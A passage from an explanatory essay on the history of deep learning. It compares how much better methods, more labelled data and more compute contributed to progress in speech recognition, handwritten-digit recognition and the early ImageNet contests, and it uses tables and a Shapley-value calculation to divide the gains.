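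*Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Maas, Qi and colleagues, 2014) provides a better comparison. Maas, Qi and colleagues trained both kinds of system on Switchboard alone and on Switchboard and Fisher together. All the deep networks here have five hidden layers. The figures are word error rates on a test from 2000, which contains Switchboard calls and calls between friends and relatives.

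| | About 300 hours | About 2,100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 29.0% | 26.9% |
| Deep network, 36 million weights | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Deep network, 200 million weights | 20.9% | 19.3% |

Replacing the older method with the larger network removes 8.1 errors per hundred words on the small dataset and 7.6 on the large one. Training on seven times more speech removes 2.1 with the older method and 1.6 with the network. Averaging the two figures for each change gives its Shapley value, which is about 7.9 of the total improvement of 9.7 for the method and about 1.9 for the data.

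The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because the set-ups processed the sound differently and the Fisher transcripts were somewhat less accurate. Careful transcripts might have made the extra speech more useful, but they are unlikely to have reversed such a wide gap between the contributions. On the Switchboard half of the test, the older system did not improve with more data (21.7% and 21.9%). Microsoft's older system had gone from 23.6% to 17.1% on those same calls, which suggests that its extra passes and speaker adaptation accounted for much of that improvement.

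Dahl and colleagues mention a similar case. A basic Gaussian-mixture system trained on their 24 hours of Bing queries got 60.4% of queries right. An earlier system got 62.9% after training on 130 hours of transcribed queries and about 2,000 more hours whose transcripts users had confirmed with a click. The best training method for Gaussian mixtures added 3.4 points on the small dataset. Even if it had added as much on the large one, the earlier system would have reached about 66%, still below the 69.6% that a deep network reached with the 24 hours. Dahl and colleagues warn that the two systems may have differed in other ways.

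These comparisons changed the amount of compute as well as the algorithm, because deep networks needed far more compute than Gaussian mixtures. Training the best Bing network took about four days with a GPU, and would have taken about three months without one. Dahl and colleagues were short of compute, although transcribed speech was available. They used only 24 hours of speech so that they could run more experiments, and estimated that training on 2,000 hours would have taken about 50 days on one GPU.

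The data also became more useful as the networks grew. Increasing the network from 36 million to 200 million weights removed 0.3 errors per hundred words when training on 300 hours of speech, but 1.3 when training on 2,100 hours. One pass of the larger network through the 300 hours took a day and a half on four GPUs. At that rate, a pass through 2,100 hours would take over ten days, so only laboratories with a lot of hardware could benefit from the larger dataset.

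### How unsupervised pre-training worked

The first successful networks all used unsupervised pre-training, which Hinton expected to matter because labels are scarce. This method built the network one layer at a time, treating each pair of neighbouring layers as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small network whose connections run in both directions.

1. The program feeds in a training example, such as 11 slices of sound. Each hidden unit computes a probability from its total input, and a random draw with that probability sets the unit to 1 or 0.
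2. The hidden units send their values back down through the same weights, which produces a reconstruction of the input.
3. The program computes the hidden units once more, this time from the reconstruction.
4. It changes the weight between input unit i and hidden unit j by

   Δw = ε(v_i h_j − v′_i h′_j)

   where v and h are the values from the real example, v′ and h′ are the values from the reconstruction, and ε sets the size of the step.
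5. After many examples, the program fixes these weights and uses the activity of the hidden units as the training data for the next layer.
6. When all the hidden layers are in place, the researchers add an output layer with random weights and train the whole network with labels and backpropagation.

Suppose an input unit and a hidden unit are both 1 for the real example, but 0.6 and 0.5 for the reconstruction. With a step size of 0.004, which Dahl and colleagues used, the weight between them rises by 0.004 × (1 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.0028. The two units will then be active together a little more often in reconstructions, closer to how often they are in real speech. The weights stop changing when the average product for each pair of units is the same for examples and reconstructions.

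During pre-training, each layer learns from the layer just below it, so no error signal has to pass through the whole stack. By the time backpropagation starts, the lower layers already detect patterns that occur in speech, and they need only small adjustments. Pre-training could therefore both make a deep network easier to train and reduce overfitting.

### Whether pre-training was necessary

Dahl and colleagues found that pre-training made no real difference to networks with a single hidden layer. Three of the early speech tasks allow a comparison of deeper networks with and without pre-training.

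| Task | Labelled speech | Random initial weights | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, six hidden layers, phone errors | about 3 hours | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Bing, two hidden layers, queries with a mistake | 24 hours | 31.8% | 30.4% |
| Switchboard, seven hidden layers, word errors | 309 hours | less than 1 point higher | about 18.5% |

Hinton and colleagues expected pre-training to help most where labelled speech is scarce. The table does not clearly show this. Pre-training removed about 4% of the errors with both 3 and 24 hours of speech, and possibly as much as 5% with 309 hours. The networks also differ in depth, which makes these results harder to compare.

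In the table, the benefit of pre-training is small compared with the deep network's advantage over Gaussian mixtures. On Switchboard, that advantage was 8.9 points, of which pre-training accounts for less than one. Even on TIMIT, the randomly initialised network would have beaten the best result available in 2009, 24.4%.

In another experiment on the Bing task, adding about 24 hours of untranscribed speech to the pre-training data raised the share of correct queries from 69.6% to 69.8%. Using the same amount of transcribed speech raised it to 71.7%. The untranscribed speech helped very little here, although the result might have been different with a thousand times as much.

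Deng and colleagues explain that when labels were plentiful, pre-training mostly brought the initial weights to about the right scale, so that the error signal neither vanished nor exploded. Researchers could get the same effect by choosing the size of the random weights carefully. They could also come close to the results of unsupervised pre-training by training a network with one hidden layer on labeled data, then inserting a second layer and training again. Rectified linear units reduced the problem further. By 2014, Maas and colleagues could omit pre-training.

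Pre-training contributed little to the networks' accuracy, but it gave researchers a reason to try training them. In 2009, few people believed that anyone could train a network with many fully connected layers from random weights. In 2012, Yu and colleagues still named pre-training, along with GPUs, as a key to their success. If someone had chosen better random weights in 2009, the same breakthrough would probably have followed without pre-training.

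### The design choices that mattered

Changing the labels improved accuracy the most on the Bing task. A network with one hidden layer got 59.3% of queries right on the development set, the recordings researchers use for tuning, when its outputs stood for phones regardless of context. When Dahl and colleagues gave it one output for each of 761 context-dependent states, it got 68.1% right, better than the 65.5% of the best Gaussian-mixture system. Going from one hidden layer to five added only another 2.2 points.

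The change needed no new recordings or transcripts, since the states came from the older recogniser. A label that picks one of 761 states can carry up to 9.6 bits, so the network can learn more from each slice. This counts as an important algorithmic change, which groups in the 1990s had passed over partly because they expected it to fail.

Depth mattered much more on Switchboard. Hinton and colleagues list a series of systems that all trained on the same 309 hours.

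| Scoring model | Numbers set in training | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 29.4 million | 27.4% |
| One hidden layer, one slice as input | 43.6 million | 29.4% |
| One hidden layer, 11 slices | 45.1 million | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers, 11 slices | 45.1 million | 19.6% |
| The same, with labels realigned by the network | 45.1 million | 18.6% |
| The same, with small weights removed | 15.2 million | 18.5% |

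The shallow and deep networks with 11 slices have the same number of weights, so they need about the same arithmetic for each slice. Going from one hidden layer to seven reduced errors by 6.1 per hundred words while data and compute stayed nearly fixed, which is some of the best evidence that the network's design mattered. But the idea of adding layers was decades old, and a network with 45 million weights, whatever its shape, was far beyond the computers of the 1990s. Compute was therefore necessary for the improvement, even though it does not explain the difference between the two networks.

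Maas and colleagues tested such choices more systematically, since earlier papers had usually changed several things at once. They used rectified linear units throughout. The next table shows how some single changes affected the word error rate.

| Change | Hours of training speech | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer to three, 36 million weights | 2,100 | 25.8% | 21.4% |
| Three hidden layers to five, 36 million weights | 2,100 | 21.4% | 20.6% |
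| Five hidden layers to seven, 36 million weights | 2,100 | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Momentum from 0.90 to 0.99 | 2,100 | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 36 million weights to 200 million, five hidden layers | 2,100 | 20.6% | 19.3% |
| Dropout, 36 million weights | 300 | 21.2% | 20.8% |

The shallow network performed poorly at every size tested. With 200 million weights in one hidden layer, it had an error rate of 24.3%, worse than a three-layer network less than a fifth as large. Adding more layers beyond five did not reduce the error rate further.

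Momentum, a minor setting, had a surprisingly large effect. It is the fraction of the previous weight change that the program adds to the next one, so that steps in a consistent direction build up speed. Most earlier speech work had used a momentum of 0.90. Raising it to 0.99 removed about as many errors as training the Gaussian-mixture system on seven times more speech had. A more modern version of the same training procedure did not further improve the word error rate.

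Convolutional networks, the design that won in object recognition, did not help in the best set-up, which adjusted the sound to each speaker. There, a convolutional network had an error rate of 22.0%, against 21.2% for an ordinary network. With plain frequency measurements, the convolutional network did better than the ordinary one, at 22.3% against 24.1%, but both were worse than the ordinary network on adjusted sound. Deng and colleagues were more optimistic about convolution across neighbouring frequencies, which allows for differences between vocal tracts. Its value seems to depend on how much the sound processing has already corrected for those differences.

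### More data after 2012

Speech recognition researchers were convinced that more data helps, and had spent decades collecting it, before neural networks overtook their methods. In *"There's No Data Like More Data"* (2023), the historian Xiaochang Li traces the title slogan to IBM's speech group, which in the 1970s and 1980s replaced linguists' rules with statistics estimated from recordings. Robert Mercer, a member of the group, is usually credited with the phrase. *Lessons from Building Acoustic Models with a Million Hours of Speech* describes how the standard collections grew from tens of hours, as in TIMIT, to hundreds in Switchboard and thousands in Fisher.

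Data had a much larger effect in the systems that came next. For *Deep Speech 2* (2015), Dario Amodei and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained the same network on different fractions of about 12,000 hours of transcribed English.

| Hours of training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% |

The first tenfold increase removed more than half of the errors, and the second removed 39% of the rest. Maas and colleagues had reduced errors by at most 8% with seven times more speech, probably in part because their extra speech came from a different collection with rougher transcripts. Baidu's network also had to learn from examples what engineers had built into the earlier systems, because it went directly from sound to letters without a pronunciation dictionary, hidden Markov states or labels from an older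 recogniser. A small dataset was therefore a much greater handicap for it.

OpenAI's Whisper (2022) took the same approach further, using 680,000 hours of audio and accompanying transcripts from the internet. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized version on different amounts of this data. Its English word error rate fell from 30.5% with about 3,400 hours to 10.9% with 54,000, but only to 9.9% with the full 680,000, more than twelve times as much. For other languages, that last increase lowered the error rate from 36.4% to 29.2%, also a much slower improvement than before.

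Recent work has focused on these other languages. *OWLS* (2025), by William Chen and colleagues, trained models with up to 18 billion weights on up to 360,000 hours of public speech in 150 languages. It fitted curves that predict the error rate from the amount of data, model size and compute. Larger models helped especially with languages that had little training speech.

Pre-training without labels has also returned, in a different form. For *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), researchers at Meta pre-trained a network on about 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech, then trained it on a much smaller transcribed collection covering more than 1,600 languages. Hinton and colleagues had predicted in 2012 that pre-training would help far more with languages that had few transcribed recordings than it did with English telephone calls.

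## Handwritten digits, with one factor changed at a time

The deep networks that beat the older speech recognisers also needed much more computation, so the speech results can't fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of the chips it ran on. Two experiments on handwritten digits separate such factors better. In 2010 a Swiss laboratory trained networks of an old design on images from 1998, using far more computation than earlier researchers had available. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 digit network and gave it later methods and more images, first separately and then together.

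### Old networks on a graphics card

The Swiss laboratory used MNIST, a set of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. By 2010 the best programs misread about 40 of the test digits. These programs combined convolution, support vector machines and unsupervised pre-training in increasingly complicated ways. Plain networks, in which every unit receives signals from every unit in the layer below, did worse. One with a single hidden layer of 800 units misread 70.

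Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether plain networks were inferior or just needed more training. They trained five of them with ordinary backpropagation, without convolution, pre-training or momentum. The units used a version of the hyperbolic tangent from 1998. A GPU ran backpropagation 40 times faster than the computer's main processor. The last column of the table multiplies the training time by 40 to estimate how long each network would have taken without the GPU.

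| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error | Hours with a GPU | Days without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 0.49% | 23 | 39 |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 0.46% | 44 | 74 |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 0.41% | 67 | 111 |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 0.35% | 115 | 191 |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 0.44% | 108 | 180 |

The best network misread 35 digits, compared with 39 and 40 for the two best earlier programs. Cireşan and colleagues call this significantly better, but a count of 35 errors can easily vary by six by chance. The safer conclusion is that the simplest kind of network matched the most elaborate methods once it had enough computation. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that processors of the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower than those of 2010. The best run would have taken about ten years on one of the older processors.

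The team drew the initial weights at random from between −0.05 and 0.05, which gives them a typical size of 0.029. With 1,000 units in the layer above, the error signal is multiplied by about 0.029 × √1,000 ≈ 0.9 at each layer. The team's S-shaped function has a slope of 1.14 at its centre, which raises the factor to about 1, so the signal could pass through nine hidden layers without dying away, at least early in training. Hinton counted bad initial weights and the wrong non-linearity among the faults of 1986, but here simple random weights and an old non-linearity were good enough.

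### What the distorted copies added

Before each pass through the training set, the program distorted all 60,000 images. It stretched or shrank each digit by up to 15 or 20%, and rotated or slanted it by up to 15 degrees, or half that for 1s and 7s because they look alike. It also bent the strokes to imitate the small involuntary movements of a hand.

The best network had about 200 weights for every training image, so overfitting would normally have been severe. Cireşan and colleagues explain that the network avoided it because it rarely saw the same image twice. They report more than 10^15 weight changes per network. In a network with 12.1 million weights, which all change after every image, this comes to

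10^15 / 12.1 million ≈ 83 million images

or nearly 1,400 versions of each original digit.

The paper doesn't report results for a network trained without distortions, so the effect of the distortions on accuracy is uncertain. The largest earlier plain network, which used pre-training but no built-in knowledge of images, had an error rate of 1%. The network with 800 hidden units, which had an error rate of 0.70%, came from the 2003 study that introduced the elastic distortions. The distortions were therefore seven years old by the time of the paper, and the improvement from 0.70% to 0.35% probably came mostly from larger networks and longer training.

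But the extra computation might have achieved little without the distortions, because a network of this size would probably have memorised the 60,000 images after 1,400 passes through them. The experiment is therefore a good test of the effect of more compute with the data held fixed, but only for a laboratory that already knew how to make distorted copies. The researchers concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they expected methods that combined both to prevail in future.

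### How much faster GPUs made training

A year earlier, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, measured the speed-up for unsupervised pre-training by comparing the same model of graphics card with a dual-core processor running highly optimised code. The GPU trained a restricted Boltzmann machine with 0.6 million weights 12.9 times faster, and one with 45 million weights 72.6 times faster. Training the larger one on a million examples took 29 minutes on the GPU and 35 hours on the processor.

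The GPU cut the training time for a four-layer network with about 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. The four earlier networks of this type that Raina and colleagues listed had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, the senior member of the Swiss team, gives three more speed-ups in the notes to his essay *2011* (2021).

| Year | What the GPU trained | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
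| 2004 | Ordinary network | 20 |
| 2006 | Shallow convolutional network | 4 |
| 2009 | Restricted Boltzmann machines, 0.6 to 45 million weights | 13 to 73 |
| 2009 | Similar networks that look at small overlapping patches | 9 to 10 |
| 2010 | Plain deep networks | 40 |
| 2011 | Deep convolutional network | 60 |

The size and shape of the network explain much of this variation. Only large calculations keep all of a GPU's processing units busy, so the patch networks, whose work consisted of many small multiplications, gained less. Karpathy later trained the 1989 digit network, with its 9,760 weights, on a GPU far more powerful than any of these, and it trained more slowly than on his laptop's CPU.

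The speed-up also depends on the processor used for comparison. Raina and colleagues' best speed-up of 73 would have been 130 if they had compared against one core instead of two. Speed-ups as different as 10 and 100 can therefore both be accurate.

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) says the move to GPUs seems to have been the turning point for deep learning, with an initial speed-up of 5 to 15 times that grew to more than 35 times by 2012. But the range of 5 to 15 is Raina and colleagues' result for sparse coding, a different technique that describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks. Their large networks sped up much more, so the initial speed-up for deep learning was probably higher.

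Schmidhuber (2022) estimates in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* that computation becomes ten times cheaper every five years. At that rate, a 40-fold speed-up equals about eight years of progress, so researchers could have repeated the 2010 result on ordinary processors by about 2018.

### Contests won without ImageNet

In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues soon improved on the Swiss team's earlier result, combining the answers of several plain networks to reduce the error rate to 0.31%. By then they had also written fast GPU code for convolutional networks. The resulting system, later called DanNet after Dan Cireşan, misread 2.42% of the MNIST test digits after one pass through the training set and 0.48% after 17. By 2012 a committee of such networks had reduced the error rate to 0.23%.

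In 2011, DanNet won contests in reading Chinese handwriting and recognising traffic signs. In 2012, it won contests in outlining structures in images and finding signs of cancer in tissue. All four contests had earlier deadlines than the ImageNet contest that AlexNet won. According to Schmidhuber, DanNet's error was 68% lower than the next-best program's on traffic signs, 26% lower in the outlining contest and 9% lower in the cancer contest.

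The traffic sign contest gives the most informative comparison. DanNet got 0.56% of the signs wrong, human test subjects 1.16%, and the next-best program, a convolutional network from LeCun's group, 1.69%. Simpler classifiers that relied on hand-designed features had error rates of about 4 to 8%, according to the results page of INI, the German institute that ran the contest. All the programs had the same training images, so data can't explain the differences between them. The two best programs both used convolution, so the gap between them must have another cause. DanNet's entry was a committee of several networks, which is practical only if each one trains quickly.

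Schmidhuber, whose history of AI has a section titled "It's the Hardware, Stupid!", takes these wins as evidence that hardware was what had been missing. In his account, researchers had published nearly all the ideas behind DanNet and AlexNet long before: ReLUs in 1969, backpropagation in 1970, the basic convolutional network in 1979 and a forerunner of dropout in 1990. The remaining task, in his view, was to make known methods run fast on GPUs. DanNet won without ReLUs or dropout, and he writes that both helped but were "not really required to win vision contests".

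This argument is strong for the contests DanNet entered. DanNet had no ImageNet to train on, and the traffic sign set, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011) describe in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, had just over 50,000 images, fewer than MNIST. However, the organisers had collected those images for the contest, so nobody can say what a program would have achieved on traffic signs in 2005.

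### Why the contests changed few minds

Hsu (2025), a historian at the Computer History Museum, replies in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that DanNet won its contests with much less data than ImageNet contains, and that its wins did not change the direction of computer vision research. The tasks were also narrow. Traffic signs use a few standard shapes and colours so that they are easy to tell apart, and a program that recognises them need not handle other kinds of object. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, claimed human-level performance on digits and traffic signs, the tasks where it was easiest to reach.

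Fast training was enough for the team to master digits, but not small photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, DanNet had an error rate of 19.5% in 2011, and a later version reached 11.2% in 2012. Both were records, but 11.2% is almost fifty times the team's 0.23% error rate on digits, even though both tasks have ten possible answers.

One sceptic in computer vision later recalled telling Hinton that he would have to show results on the real-world datasets that vision researchers used. So besides making a program more accurate through its training images, a dataset can make the program's success convincing through its test images. Hsu's reply is mainly about persuasion. It explains well why the field changed direction in 2012 rather than 2011, but it doesn't refute Schmidhuber's claim that fast hardware made convolutional networks win.

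Other evidence does count against a pure hardware explanation. Researchers had trained convolutional networks on GPUs since 2006, but according to Raschka's *Machine Learning FAQ*, the early programs were less flexible and could not, for example, update the weights after every image. The software had to improve as well as the hardware. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) calls the falling cost of computation an "obviously incomplete" explanation of why neural networks took so long to succeed, because the breakthrough in computer vision also involved many other innovations. It adds that social factors, such as opposition from a leading AI scientist, held the field back.

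Schmidhuber also has a stake in whether ReLUs and dropout were essential. If they weren't, and the rest of AlexNet was old, then AlexNet added little to what his team had already done with DanNet. He acknowledges the apparent conflict of interest in writing a history in which his own team is prominent. The contest results don't depend on his interpretation, but they don't establish that the newer techniques were unnecessary, because winning four contests without them doesn't show how much they would have helped on a harder task.

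### The hardware lottery

It was partly luck that the available chips suited neural networks. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) describes a research idea as winning the lottery when it succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost this lottery for decades and then won it.

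From the 1970s on, the performance of general-purpose processors improved so predictably that specialised chips were a bad investment. By the time a company had spent years designing one, ordinary processors had nearly caught up. Engineers built special machines for AI in the 1980s and early 1990s, but many were designed for the logical languages of symbolic AI. The few chips for neural networks were expensive to redesign and had no mass market. GPUs had a mass market because millions of people bought them to play games. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits this large and competitive market with driving down their price.

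Hooker's technical explanation is that an ordinary processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The data comes through a narrow channel, and a plain network with millions of weights needs a lot of it for very little arithmetic. The processor has to fetch each weight from memory for just one multiplication and one addition.

The 2010 digit networks show how much this matters. Cireşan and colleagues' program changed up to 5 billion weights a second. A weight takes up four bytes, and the program has to read it on the way up through the layers, read it again on the way down, and then read and rewrite it to change it. That makes 16 bytes per weight, or

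5 billion × 16 bytes = 80 gigabytes a second

Raina and colleagues put the memory speed of the same graphics card at about 100 gigabytes a second, several times that of the ordinary processors of the time. By this rough estimate, the program was running close to the limit of the card's memory speed. A chip with as many arithmetic units but slower memory would have been much less useful. Training on a batch of images at once reduces the problem, because the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for the whole batch.

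Hooker illustrates the difference with two experiments in learning to recognise cats. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. She describes a similar lottery in software. Until the 1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to program.

Hooker overstates some of her claims. She writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with several layers on ordinary processors, but LeCun's group did so in 1989 with a small convolutional network. She also credits DanNet with a jump in performance on ImageNet in 2011, whereas the team had reported results on digits, toy objects and CIFAR-10.

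The main difficulty for her argument, which she acknowledges, is that it is hard to test whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. MNIST comes unusually close to such a test. Plain networks trained with backpropagation trailed the best methods in 2003 and matched them in 2010, on the same digits and with the same kind of distortions. But rival methods could use GPUs too, and researchers had adapted support vector machines to run on them by 2008. Neural networks had the further advantage that researchers could use the extra speed to train bigger networks for longer, which made them more accurate.

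Her example of a possible present-day loser is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs, which are optimised for the matrix multiplications that existing networks need. Researchers may therefore have abandoned it for reasons that have little to do with its merits.

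### The 1989 network with later methods

Karpathy's experiment took the chips of 1989 into account but changed the methods and the data. He rebuilt the network that LeCun's group had trained on 7,291 postcode digits. The original images are probably lost, so he substituted MNIST digits, shrank them to the original 16 by 16 pixels and drew random sets of the original sizes. He also had to guess some design details that the 1989 paper left out.

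The original network misclassified 102 of its 2,007 test digits. Karpathy's copy misclassified 82, which is close enough for a comparison, although MNIST may be a slightly easier set. He then added later methods one after another, without changing the 7,291 training images or the size of the network.

| Method added | Passes through the training set | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 82 |
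| Modern output units and error measure | 23 | 87 |
| Modern rule for the size of each weight change | 23 | 72 |
| Images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLUs | 80 | 32 |

With the modern output units and error measure, the network classified every training digit correctly but made slightly more mistakes on the test digits because it was overfitting. The last two changes reduced overfitting and produced most of the improvement. Shifting the images removed 29 errors, more than half of the total improvement, and could have been programmed in 1989. Dropout and ReLUs together removed another 11.

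ReLUs contributed little to those 11. When Karpathy put them into the original network without changing anything else, he saw no substantial gain. ReLUs help keep the error signal from dying away, which is not a serious problem in a network with only three hidden layers.

Together, the methods removed about 60% of the errors and made training almost four times longer. The original had trained for three days on a workstation, so the improved version would have needed about 12. LeCun's group could have waited that long. A large improvement on this task required neither faster computers nor more labels. The group lacked some simple methods that nobody had yet thought of or tried. Karpathy seems to have compared versions on the test digits themselves, without a separate set for tuning, so the figure of 32 errors may be slightly too low.

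### The same network with more data

Karpathy also trained the unimproved network on 50,000 digits, about seven times as many. It then made 54 errors. With both the larger dataset and the later methods, it made 24.

The run that made 54 errors used more computation as well as more data. The network went through the 50,000 images 100 times, for 5 million training steps, compared with 167,693 in the baseline. That is about 30 times as much computation and would have taken three months on the 1989 workstation. With the baseline's number of steps, the network would have gone through the larger dataset only 3.4 times, and Karpathy doesn't report how well it would have done.

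He found that extra passes through the original 7,291 images did not help much, so the network needed the new images to benefit from longer training. The reverse may also be true. The 28 errors removed are best credited to data and compute together. The later methods also used more computation, but only about three and a half times as many steps.

### Dividing the improvement with the Shapley value

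The later methods and the larger dataset together removed 58 errors. The later methods removed 50 when Karpathy used them with the old dataset, but only 30 when he used them with the larger one. The larger dataset removed 28 errors with the old methods and only 8 with the later ones. The separate gains add up to 78, 20 more than the combined gain, because either change could have corrected those 20 errors.

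The Shapley value is a standard way of dividing such a total. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, published it in 1953 as a rule for sharing out what a group of people earn by working together. Let v(S) be the number of errors removed by a set of factors S, and let n be the number of factors. The share of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other factors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in it. The second bracket is what i adds to the factors in S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly those factors come before i. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable factors get equal shares, a factor that never changes anything gets nothing, and the shares for two tests combined are the sums of the shares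 for each.

With two factors there are only two orders, so each has a weight of one half.

| Order | Errors removed by methods | Errors removed by data |
|---|---|---|
| Methods first | 50 | 8 |
| Data first | 30 | 28 |
| Average | 40 | 18 |

Methods account for 40 of the 58 errors removed (69%) and data for 18 (31%). The share for methods is nearly the same, at 71%, if the calculation uses percentage reductions in errors (more exactly, their logarithms) instead of counts.

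With two factors, the gap between the Shapley values equals the gap between what each factor achieves alone, which here is 50 − 28 = 22. Random variation in the counts of 32 and 54 errors gives this gap a standard error of about 9. Methods probably contributed more, but the ratio of roughly two to one is not precise.

The definition of a method matters even more. Shifted images count as an algorithmic change here because they need no new labels, and they removed 29 errors in the sequence of methods. Classing them as extra data could easily reverse the ranking. The division also depends on comparing three decades of ideas with only a sevenfold increase in data. With seventy times as many images, data might have received a larger share.

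### Why digits are a poor guide to photographs

These shares don't transfer to large photographs. One reason is that a short program can imitate much of the variety in handwriting by rotating, resizing and slightly warping images of digits. Such distortions can't turn a photograph of a dog's face into one of the same dog from behind, or change the background from a sofa to a snowy field. More of the variety in photographs has to come from real images, which should make labelled data more valuable than it was for digits.

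The 1989 network has only 9,760 weights, which limits how much it can store, so extra images soon stop helping. In speech recognition, Maas and colleagues found that a larger network gained more from additional recordings than a smaller one did. Karpathy thought that with a 1989 computer he would soon have reached the limit of what the network could do. He did not test a larger network, so his experiment gives no estimate of how much compute would have helped by making one possible.

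Algorithmic changes could also matter more for photographs. ReLUs made little difference to a network with three hidden layers, but they might help much more in a deeper one, where the error signal must pass back through more layers. Karpathy makes the same point about several later inventions, which mainly stabilize the training of very large networks and would have helped little in 1989. Methods could therefore account for a larger or smaller share of the improvement on photographs than on digits.

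## The ImageNet dataset and the contests before neural networks won

Recognising objects in photographs takes many real images with reliable labels, and researchers had few of these until the ImageNet dataset supplied them in 2009. No deep networks were entered in the first two ImageNet contests, so the results show how well the older methods could perform with this data.

### How Fei-Fei Li's team built ImageNet

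When Fei-Fei Li became a professor at Princeton University in January 2007, Caltech 101 was one of the standard image collections. She had spent a few months as a doctoral student selecting and labelling its 9,000 images. Researchers usually trained on 15 to 30 images for each of its 101 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the ImageNet contest. PASCAL, an older yearly contest and the model for ImageNet's, had 19,737 images in 20 categories by 2010.

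Larger collections existed, but they had drawbacks. TinyImages (2008) contained 80 million pictures from the internet, but each was only 32 by 32 pixels and nobody had checked the labels. Another collection had detailed labels for 636,748 images and video frames, but researchers had to pay for it. Photographs were plentiful by then, but few had labels that someone had checked.

Li wanted a dataset with every kind of object that people commonly see. One vision scientist had estimated that there were about 30,000 such kinds. She took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that "whippet" comes under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". She left out verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns such as "truth", and about 22,000 categories remained.

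The team entered the name of each category into several image search engines. An engine returned at most about a thousand results for a query, so the team added words from higher in the hierarchy ("whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. People then had to check whether each picture showed a whippet. Li had planned to hire students, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that the work would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people around the world do small tasks for pay, cut the time to about two years.

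The workers made mistakes and disagreed, especially about unusual categories. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, at least ten people voted on a sample of images from each category. The team used these votes to work out how many people had to agree before a label was reliable. The label "Burmese cat" needed more votes than "cat", so the often-quoted figure of three checks per image is probably an average. An independent group found that 99.7% of the labels in a sample were correct. By 2014 the dataset had 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories.

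Building ImageNet would not have been practical in 1995, before large image search engines and online labour markets existed. Hinton treats small datasets and slow computers as separate obstacles, but both became less of a problem as computing became cheaper and more people went online.

### Why colleagues doubted the project

A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far". Many colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the time would benefit from so many images. Li had seen her own algorithms improve when she trained them on Caltech 101. But before ImageNet, she recalled in an interview quoted by Understanding AI, "people did not believe in data". The leading vision conference accepted her paper in 2009, but only as a poster.

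These doubts were reasonable for researchers who thought that progress came from better design, because a million more examples would do little to improve a design. Most of them believed that a vision system had to be carefully built by someone who understood the task. According to the 2017 prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the leading vision conference once rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because a neural network offered no insight into how to design such a system.

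In the same interview, Li attributed the breakthrough to three elements of modern AI coming together for the first time in 2012: neural networks, big data in the form of ImageNet, and GPU computing. She was right about object recognition on this scale, but speech researchers had already trained deep networks on GPUs in 2009, using about a million labelled slices of sound.

### The contests of 2010 and 2011

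Li built a contest around the dataset to attract attention to it. The organisers chose 1,000 categories that did not overlap and supplied about 1.2 million training images. Entrants labelled a separate set of at least 100,000 test images, with up to five guesses for each. The table lists the two best entries of the first two years, and the best entry of 2012 that did not use a neural network.

| Year | Team | Main method | Top-5 error |
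|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, with two American universities | Sparse coding and support vector machines | 28.2% |
| 2010 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Fisher vectors and support vector machines | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Compressed Fisher vectors and support vector machines | 25.8% |
| 2011 | University of Amsterdam | Colour descriptors and support vector machines | 31.0% |
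| 2012 | University of Tokyo | Fisher vectors and other linear classifiers | 26.2% |

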